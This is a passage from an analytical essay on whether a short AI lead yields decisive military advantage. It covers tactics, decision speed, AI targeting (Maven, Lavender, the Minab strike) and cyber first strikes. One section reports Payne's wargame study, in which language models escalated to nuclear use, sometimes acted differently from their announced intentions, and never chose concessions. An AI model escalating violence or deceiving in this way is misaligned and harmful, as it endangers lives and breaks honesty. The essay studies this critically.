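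These methods can easily outweigh a small edge in weapons. Suppose a shell kills five soldiers when they stand together but only one when they spread out. A gun that fires 20 per cent more shells would kill 1.2 of the spread-out soldiers in the time the old gun took to kill five standing together.

The war in Ukraine supports much of this. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line and recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in about a week. In the summer of 2023 it attacked deep Russian defences in the south and failed to break through. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* attributes the failure to Russia's fortifications and to the Dnipro river, which shortened the line Russia had to hold and let it concentrate its forces. Ukraine's new brigades had only a few months of training, so their lack of skill may also have contributed.

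Small drones have since made hiding much harder. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine watched the front almost continuously, and vehicles were in danger many kilometres behind it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated early that year that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment, even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach their targets. Infantry often moved in groups of two or three and spent most of their time underground.

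This is the dispersion and cover that Biddle describes, taken to an extreme. Under his theory, skilled attackers can still advance, but drones have made them suffer very heavy losses when they do. In 2024 Russia gained about 4,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and took enormous casualties. The new technology helped both sides stop attacks but did not allow either to rout the other.

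### What AI could change

AI could supply skill as well as technology. Software could detect that a scout had missed a radio check, choose better positions for tanks, or coordinate artillery with an attack. If rivals could get such help, even from models some months behind the best, a poorly trained army might stop making the mistakes that ruined Iraq's. It would still need soldiers who dig in when instructed and officers who trust the software's warnings.

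Under Biddle's theory, though, better technology for the attacker leaves the defender less room for mistakes. An AI that took only seconds to detect a badly hidden radio or a gap between two units could let an attacker exploit errors that good armies now get away with. Against such an attacker, an army that is competent by today's standards might do as badly as Iraq's did.

Better detection would hurt whichever side has to move. Suppose a vehicle crossing 10 kilometres of open ground has a 10 per cent chance per kilometre of being found and destroyed. About 35 per cent of vehicles get across. If AI doubles the risk to 20 per cent, only 11 per cent do. Defenders can stay dug in, so when both sides have the technology, it mainly protects the side under attack. It would help the attacker only if the defender lacked it or if it could find stationary troops underground.

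Finding an army has often been harder than planners expected. In 1991 Iraq moved several brigades to attack the Marines without suffering heavy losses from the air on the way, even though the coalition controlled the sky. In 2003 American sensors should have revealed the largest Iraqi counterattack of that war well in advance, but MIT Technology Review (2004) reports that the technology "fell far short of expectations".

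AI might also make tanks harder to find by producing better decoys, such as dummy tanks with realistic heat and false radio traffic. At 73 Easting the Americans fired at any pile of sand they saw, and some had nothing behind them. If an army hides 100 tanks among 1,000 decoys, and the enemy's AI recognises 90 per cent of the tanks but mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for tanks, the enemy will attack 90 tanks and 100 decoys, wasting more than half its missiles. If better AI cuts the share of decoys mistaken for tanks to 2 per cent, the enemy will attack only 20 decoys. More convincing decoys could then push that share back up, and the advantage would depend on which side had improved more recently.

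The Gulf War therefore supports a narrower claim than Aschenbrenner draws from it, because a coalition with much better equipment and soldiers routed an Iraqi army that handled its forces badly. A country a few months ahead in AI might have only slightly better equipment than its rival and no advantage in skill. In the simulation that came closest to testing technology against a competent enemy, only the attackers had thermal sights, yet they lost about 50 vehicles and destroyed 30.

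## How much faster decisions are worth

When American tanks reached the main Iraqi line at 73 Easting, many Iraqi crews were sheltering from what they thought was another air raid. They were still reacting to the previous weeks of the war. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot who flew in Korea and later lectured on strategy, thought a quicker side could repeatedly make its enemy react to a situation that had already changed.

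In combat, a force repeats a decision cycle that Boyd divided into observe, orient (interpret), decide and act, nicknamed the "OODA loop". He claimed that the side with the faster cycle makes the other respond to situations that have already passed, so the slower side's actions fit the situation less and less well until its commanders become confused and its units stop working together.

AI can speed up much of this cycle, but the value of that speed depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, and an attacker spots it at a random moment in that period. If the attacker needs 20 minutes to strike, it will hit the launcher a third of the time. If it needs only 10 minutes, it will hit the launcher two thirds of the time, so halving the delay doubles the hits. If the launcher stays put for ten hours, the same improvement raises the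 hit rate only from 97 to 98 per cent.

### Seconds in a fight, months in a campaign

Seconds matter most within a single engagement. A cruise missile that skims the sea at 280 metres per second comes over the horizon about 25 kilometres from a warship and arrives 90 seconds later. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in 28 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to decide whether to shoot uses up a ninth of the available time against the slower missile and more than a third against the faster one. In *Hyperwar*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre expects armed forces to automate wherever shooting a split second earlier greatly improves the odds of survival.

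A small lead in AI may add little here, because simple automation already reacts faster than people. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles. If the leader's software reacts in a thousandth of a second and the follower's in a hundredth, the time it takes to turn the gun still limits both.

Having no automation, or depending on a radio link, is a bigger handicap. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues had players fight a tabletop battle between American and Russian ground forces. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that were easier to exploit than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles, and players often used the remote ones as bait. The researchers wrote the rules on jamming and autonomy themselves, so these results depend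 on their assumptions.

Planning a campaign faster usually saves little time, because moving ships and supplies takes much longer than making the plan. The coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf before it attacked Iraq in 1991, and having a perfect plan on the first day would not have sped up the ships.

Quick planning becomes more valuable once fighting starts and the first plan fails. At Sedan in May 1940, French commanders took all night to organise a counterattack against German infantry who had just crossed the river Meuse. By the time it began in the morning, German tanks had started to cross too. The French were hours too late, so a staff that planned in one hour would have done almost as well as one that planned in one second.

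### The limit on faster strikes

The time from detecting a target to striking it lies between these extremes. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes: 15 to confirm what the sensors have found, 20 for people to decide, 15 to move an aircraft into position and 10 for the weapon to reach the target. If AI made the decision instantly, the strike would still take 40 minutes. A crew that handles one target at a time could then carry out 60/40 = 1.5 times as many strikes.

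An edge of 1.5 is still useful. Under Lanchester's square law, if two forces are the same size, the one with this edge would destroy the other and have 58 per cent of its units left. But a rival can get most of the same gain with worse AI. If its software decides only ten times faster than people do, its strike takes 42 minutes, and a leader whose AI decides instantly has an edge of only 1.05.

Much of the gain from faster decisions may not require advanced AI. Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns each target to a suitable gun nearby, with cutting the wait for artillery fire from about 20 minutes to one or two. Both sides in Ukraine now use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

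The limit of 1.5 applies to the time each strike takes. The number of strikes per day can grow much more if it is limited by a shortage of staff. Suppose a headquarters can approve 100 targets a day, but its aircraft and missiles could hit 1,000. Software that lets it approve ten times as many targets will increase its strikes tenfold, even if each one takes as long as before. Approving targets even faster won't increase strikes further until the headquarters gets more aircraft or missiles.

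### Maven and the targeting staff

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, mostly relieves this staff shortage. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons could hit them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just collecting data, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

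The best-known measurement comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. This hundredfold saving in staff was measured on practice targets, not in combat.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack or reject a target. If 20 people split that work, with one person per target, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

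That is very little time to catch the software's mistakes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 2024 figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS describes large improvements since then but doesn't give a newer error rate.

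### Machine-written plans

The US Air Force has tested AI planning in a series of experiments called DASH. The second, in 2025, involved choosing aircraft and weapons to attack a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

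Some of the machines' plans would not have worked. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the errors as subtle, such as proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025), rated the machines' accuracy on par with people's. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also write bad plans.

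Checking the plans uses up most of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, whether people or machines wrote it, checking all ten machine plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff spent writing their three. With checking included, the machines' speed advantage per plan falls from 400 times to less than four times.

The third experiment, in September 2025, gave a stronger result. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of those plans would have worked. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans would have worked, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

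This comparison sets the best of several tools against typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents, and one participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the tool's data beforehand. None of the tools was ready for real operations.

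Writing these plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an order that units can carry out. If every step took equally long, making one instant would speed up the whole process by about 8 per cent. The Air Force would have to automate most of the other steps to come close to the experiment's speed.

The US Army has had similar results with COA-GPT, an experimental planner built on a language model. In a military version of the video game *StarCraft II*, it produced plans within seconds, but its forces suffered more casualties than those of other AI methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), the Italian army officer Vincenzo Gallitelli warns planners against relying too much on what a computer can count. He compares such reliance to the American use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

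### Gaza and Iran

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said that one AI system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the fighting in 2021, whereas Israel had previously produced about 50 per year. By his account, Israel attacked about half of the system's targets.

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although a check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

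The American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test so far. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, while people still made every final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Chatham House cautioned in March that it was unclear exactly how far American forces relied on Maven and other AI tools, so the tenfold increase may have other causes too.

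The pace then fell. Harding gives 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 targets after a month. If these figures count the same thing, the daily average was about 450 from day 2 to day 11 and 400 for the rest of the month. Maven had not become slower, so something else probably limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets.

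On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite pictures had shown a playground and separate entrances for years, and some analysts had noticed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI.

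The mistake was in the database long before the war, so AI did not create it. But haste seems to have removed a chance to correct it. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Rechecking might not have caused much delay. If comparing old and new satellite pictures takes half an hour per target, 42 analysts on 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. They could also have checked this target before the war. Without such checks, a staff that approves ten times as many targets at the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes.

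### When more targets do not help

Finding targets faster helps only if a country has weapons to hit them with. A country with 10,000 guided missiles can fire 100 a day for 100 days, or 1,000 a day for ten. The faster pace may be worth it if it destroys launchers before they fire or planes before they take off. But if the faster pace doesn't end the war, the country runs out of missiles sooner. European air forces began to run short of guided bombs less than a month after they started bombing Libya in 2011.

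Targets can also run out before weapons do. By July, O'Connor reports, Cooper had told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But Iran was still attacking American forces in late November, and few oil tanker crews dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

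The war with Iran suggests that fast decisions may not be enough to win a war, even for a country that also has far better aircraft and sensors. American strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, but his son took over and the war went on. However, the United States was trying to coerce a large country mainly from the air, so the result is weaker evidence about a battle between two armies, in which the slower one might lose its forces before it could adapt.

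Governments also have to agree on what they want, and AI does little to speed that up. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, allied governments argued over individual targets. Military staff who could pick targets in seconds would still have had to wait for those governments to agree.

The enemy can also exploit the leader's speed by feeding the leader false information. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Livingstone that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting. In Boyd's terms, completing the cycle sooner doesn't help a side that has observed the wrong thing. If that side fires at a decoy within seconds, it also reveals where its guns are.

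### Escalation at machine speed

Two fast systems could escalate a war before either government understands what is happening. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with one 10 per cent stronger. If each response takes one second, the sixtieth comes after a minute and is about 300 times as strong as the first attack. If people take an hour over each response, reaching the same point takes two and a half days, which gives the governments time to talk to each other.

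Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and share prices plunged, then largely recovered, within about half an hour. A five-second pause in trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall. Two countries at war have no comparable institution that can impose a pause on both of them.

Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, which slows escalation and limits the benefit of instant decisions. The danger of rapid escalation is greatest with cyberattacks and weapons already within range. Scharre describes a future in which people can no longer follow the fighting and may be unable to end a war when they choose, but considers it unlikely in the near or medium term.

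Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, another former head of Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries that AI could still lead to disaster less directly, because it also shapes the ordinary intelligence that leaders see in a crisis. An error could pass from one system to the next, and leaders with only minutes to decide are especially likely to trust a machine too much.

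*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

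At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when it was losing.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost to the other models every time. When the scenario set a final turn, it always crossed the threshold and won 75 per cent of its games. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some did so again just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

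All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident. When a leader has already escalated almost to all-out war, a technical fault can be enough to start it.

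These games are weak evidence about escalation in seconds, because their deadlines were measured in turns, not time. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the scenarios' effect. Every game produced a winner, and a model about to lose on the last turn had little reason to hold back, whereas a real government has to live with the consequences. The models are also older than the best ones now available, and no people played.

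Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This finding is a reason to keep people involved in decisions to escalate, but it doesn't show what a government would do with a model's advice.

A leader that keeps people involved gives up some of its speed. In the 60-minute strike, keeping 10 of the 20 minutes for human checks reduces the gain from 1.5 to 1.2. A warship with a missile 28 seconds away doesn't have time for even a one-minute check, so its officers have to decide beforehand when the software may fire.

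## Striking first in cyberspace

Aschenbrenner suggested that a country with superintelligence could shut down a rival's military by hacking it. Hacking is the attack best suited to a lead of only a few months, because a country can copy software immediately without building new factories. It also most clearly favours whoever moves first.

Countries prepare cyberattacks in peacetime by breaking into a rival's networks and staying there unnoticed. When war starts, the attacker can disrupt radars, telephones and power stations all within a few minutes, before any bombs land. The advantage then fades as the victim disconnects machines, restores them from backups and repairs the flaws that let the attacker in.

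The attacker can also lose its access before using it. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* compares hacking to older kinds of sabotage. A government that finds an intrusion can delete the malicious program and repair the flaw, much as it can arrest a spy it catches. In a crisis, a country that has spent years getting into its rival's networks has a reason to use that access before losing it.

The strength of this pressure depends on how quickly others discover secret flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 such flaws, found that they lasted almost seven years on average and that outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent in a year. At that rate, a country with 20 ways into its rival's networks, each relying on one flaw, would lose about one a year and could wait without losing much access. If the rival's AI found and repaired 30 per cent of them every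 month, only seven would be left after three months. Better defence could therefore make a crisis more dangerous for a while, because the attacker would have to strike soon or lose the chance.

The rival also has a reason to hurry, since a first strike against it may destroy the networks it would use to hit back. A country that fears losing contact with its forces may also authorize commanders in advance to act without orders. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises this danger for nuclear weapons.

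### From a software flaw to a paralysed command

Suppose the leader's AI finds 1,000 unknown flaws in software its rival uses, and the leader wants to disable the rival's air defence command for the first few hours of a war. Most of the flaws may be useless for this, because they are in ordinary office software and the command's network is not connected to the internet. Getting into such a network may take a spy, a bribed technician or an infected device that somebody carries inside.

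Once inside a network, attackers have to understand the systems they have reached. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) points out that much of the knowledge engineers need to run industrial machinery is passed on without being written down. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, a kind of detail that computers generally don't hold. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. An AI that read every file on a network would still miss anything that nobody had recorded, although it might work some of it out from the design of the machines.

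The attacks also have to work at the right moment. A routine update or a replaced server can close off access the night before the strike. If the rival runs its air defences from ten command posts and the attack on each one has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only 35 per cent.

The leader then has to find out whether its cyberattacks worked. A satellite can photograph the wreckage of a bombed radar, but a radar that has gone quiet may be broken, or its crew may have switched it off to avoid detection. If commanders don't trust that the cyberattack worked, they will bomb the radar anyway, and the hackers will have saved them little.

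Even a successful attack may leave the rival with landlines, radios or couriers. Suppose each of the ten posts has three separate links, and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one. On average, about seven posts would lose all contact, and there is a 4 per cent chance that all ten would. Silencing seven posts would greatly help a bombing raid. But the other three could still direct missiles, and so could crews at the silent posts if they had orders to fire at anything overhead.

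### The Viasat attack

The best-documented attempt at something like this came on 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* dates the start of the attack on its satellite internet service to about 5 a.m. Kyiv time. Just over an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe began to drop off the network, and within about 45 minutes tens of thousands were offline, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine. The attackers had reached the part of the network that manages the modems and used it to overwrite data in the modems' memory.

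Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but Stanford FSI's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications* reports that many terminals were still offline more than two weeks later. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

Russia's hack of the satellite company Viasat may have hardly affected the fighting in Ukraine. The security researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade called it the biggest known hack of the war and "the most concerted effort to disable Ukrainian military capabilities" in MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). In March 2022, the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean military communications. According to Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*,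 he later explained that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines, that satellite links were a backup, and that commanders could still coordinate.

Some readers objected that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, so losing Viasat as a backup must have hurt once Russia jammed their radios. Zhora also had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that it had too few Viasat terminals for the loss to matter much, and the mobile phone network never went down. Jamming seems to have done more harm. One Ukrainian tank commander said it had left military communications "completely paralyzed".

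### Iran and Venezuela

American cyberattacks since 2025 appear to have helped more, although the public evidence comes mostly from officials who won't give details. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), when the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, American hackers disrupted a separate military system connected to the sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the American bombers. The hackers attacked a weak point elsewhere on the network, which was easier than breaking into systems at the fortified sites.

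American forces hit all three sites in less than half an hour, so the disruption did not have to last long. Israel had also been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week, and nobody has shown how many missiles Iran could otherwise have fired.

The US raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is a much weaker case. President Trump credited "a certain expertise" with turning off the city's lights, and many reports took this to mean a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of bullet holes and wrecked equipment at Venezuelan electrical substations. Experts who reviewed the evidence said the physical damage was enough to explain the power cuts. A Venezuelan engineer whose team worked in the country said the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, which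 also fits physical damage.

Venezuela was an easy target in any case. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out that the country's grid had been failing for years and its air defences may have been in poor repair. RUSI also considers bombing a more certain way to disable infrastructure than hacking. A large cyberattack could have exposed network access that the United States might prefer to keep for monitoring the Venezuelan government afterwards.

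Israel and the United States had their clearest success on 28 February 2026, at the start of their war with Iran. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Israel had spent years gathering intelligence on Tehran and had broken into nearly all the city's traffic cameras and its mobile phone networks. This access helped confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting officials at his compound. Hackers then disrupted nearby mobile phones so that his guards could not be warned, and an air strike killed him. The operation also depended on spies. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that the CIA had passed Israel information from human sources about where Khamenei would be.

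The wider effect on Iran's forces is harder to judge. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said cyber and space operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". But Iran still struck American bases in four Gulf states, so either its commanders could communicate or its missile crews already had their orders. Jamming may also account for some of the disruption. Charles Galbreath, a retired Space Force officer, suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran* that the United States would have wanted to cut Iran's satellite links.

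About four hours into the war, Iran's government shut down the country's internet. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* puts traffic at 4 per cent of normal and attributes most of the fall to the government. Uren suggests that the more damage hackers do, the more likely their victim is to take such a drastic step, which limits what the hackers can do next. The cameras had already lost much of their value by then, because officials had abandoned their routines and gone to bunkers.

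Striking first may also have weakened Iran's reply. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* suggests that Iranian hackers were fairly quiet at first because air strikes, American or Israeli hacking and their own government's blackout had taken away the equipment and connections they needed. This is some of the best evidence for a first-mover advantage in cyberspace, but the advantage did not carry over to the rest of the war, which was still going on in late November.

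In each of these American operations, aircraft were ready to exploit the confusion within minutes, and the enemy was much weaker. Erica Lonergan, who once directed a US commission on cyber policy, told The Record that she would not draw conclusions from Iran and Venezuela about a conflict with China.

### What AI can find

Hackers spent months or years preparing some of these operations, and AI is making parts of that work much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. At the time, more than 99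 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed.

The best American models were also far ahead of China's Kimi K3 in the government tests on known Chrome flaws. But those tests used software that anyone can download, and they are weak evidence of how well a model would do against a military system it had never seen.

Criminals have become faster too. Uren cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took an average of almost 100 minutes in 2021 to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, and now take about 30. Uren attributes only part of the speedup to AI and notes that intruders still use familiar methods, so familiar precautions still work.

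### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies have not said which encryption methods they affect. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

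For a time, two companies and one government knew of encryption flaws that their rivals probably didn't know about. The government then used part of this lead for defence. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies announced the flaws and saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, separately called the flaws "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the flaws are hard to exploit now but endanger secrets that must be kept for years.

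*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages rattled markets. CyberScoop took the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

The lead will probably be short. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently within months, so a third could do the same, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. A Chinese laboratory eight months behind might get there by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched to newer encryption by then, several years earlier than they first expected. They will use American standards that are based on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Armed forces with old radios and satellites may need longer, and could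 be exposed in the meantime.

A weakness of this kind is most useful for spying. It might let a government read a rival's messages or pass off a false order as a real one, but it would not switch off a radar. Keeping the weakness secret also leaves the government's own banks and hospitals exposed, because it can't warn them without alerting its rivals. Nobody outside the US government knows whether it used the weaknesses before announcing them.

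### Speed, intensity and control

Many scholars think that cyberspace favours the attacker, although *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus. Slayton argues that attackers have mostly succeeded because they had simpler goals and because their victims managed their computers badly. A defender can check software before anyone uses it and has complete access to its own systems, whereas an attacker sees only part of those systems. On this view, AI could greatly help a badly run organisation by checking its software, but the organisation would still have to know which computers it owned and act on the warnings.

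Maschmeyer is more sceptical about what hackers can achieve, even against poor defences, and argues that they must trade off speed, intensity and control. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes or the victim notices them. A bigger effect requires entering more systems, which creates more chances of discovery. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for, and a security company in Belarus found it. Careful preparation reduces these risks but can take so long that the attack comes too late.

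A surprise attack that disarmed a major power would need to be fast, devastating and precise, but Maschmeyer thinks hackers can maximise at most two of these at once. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) adds that cyberattacks tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. It was a reply to *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), which objected that the theory ignored several key factors.

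AI could ease the trade-off, because copies of one model can study hundreds of networks at the same time. But size makes an operation harder to hide. If hackers enter 200 networks and run a 1 per cent risk of discovery in each, there is an 87 per cent chance that somebody notices at least one intrusion. If better AI cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per network, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. After one discovery, the victim's own AI could search every other network for the same signs. The success of a large operation therefore depends on whether AI improves more at hiding intrusions or at detecting them.

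### When both sides use AI

A simple model suggests that AI will help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, imagine software with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If each side finds flaws at random and the defender repairs every one it finds, the number that the attacker can still use is on average:

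A × (N − D)/N

The table shows what happens with 1,000 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | About 10 |

When both sides put more effort into finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender starts to fix those the attacker has found faster than the attacker finds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that automated tools could eventually favour defence decisively, if the tools find flaws faster than programmers create them.

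The same formula also shows how a small edge could become a large one. Suppose the leader's AI finds 990 of the 1,000 flaws and the follower's finds 900. The leader can use 990 × 0.1 = 99 flaws against the follower, and the follower can use 900 × 0.01 = 9 against the leader. The leader's edge of 1.1 to 1 in finding flaws becomes 11 to 1 in usable ones. The result may be even more lopsided if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If all of the follower's 900 were among the leader's 990, the leader would have 90 usable flaws and the follower none.

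To keep this advantage, though, the leader must hide its repairs from its rival. That is hard when both countries run the same commercial software, since a company that fixes a flaw normally sends the fix to all its customers. Slayton warns that a government that keeps flaws secret for later attacks leaves its own infrastructure open to attack through the same flaws. The leader avoids this problem if it targets software built specifically for the rival's military, but it may be unable to get a copy for its AI to examine.

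The model is also too favorable to defenders, because it treats a flaw as repaired the moment they find it. Suppose both sides find 900 flaws but the defender has repaired only half of those it found. The attacker can then use 900 × 0.55 = 495, almost twice the attacker's best result in the table. Mythos Preview found flaws far faster than people could fix them, so at that stage the same discoveries would have helped an attacker more than a defender.

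AI can also write repairs. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. Installing a repair often takes longer than writing it. A navy has to check that an update won't disable a ship's weapons, and it may have to wait until the ship returns to port to install it. Cutting this delay from a year to a week may protect an armed force more than having a slightly better AI model would.

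Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of striking first, so even a future that favours defence could be dangerous in a crisis. An attacker that has only ten usable flaws left, and whose rival is about to find them, has more reason to strike soon than one with hundreds.

A short lead also leaves little time to prepare. Israel took years to get into Tehran's networks. If a comparable effort against a stronger rival would normally take five years, a leader eight months ahead would have to finish it more than seven times faster, before the rival's AI became good enough to find the same flaws.

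## The race between weapons and countermeasures

The argument's third premise is that an AI edge lasts until the leader can use it. In wartime, this depends on the adaptation cycle, through which armies lose the benefit of most new weapons. After one side introduces a weapon, the enemy works out what is hitting it and finds a countermeasure, which is a change in equipment or tactics that cancels the weapon's benefit. The first side then has to change the weapon or introduce another.

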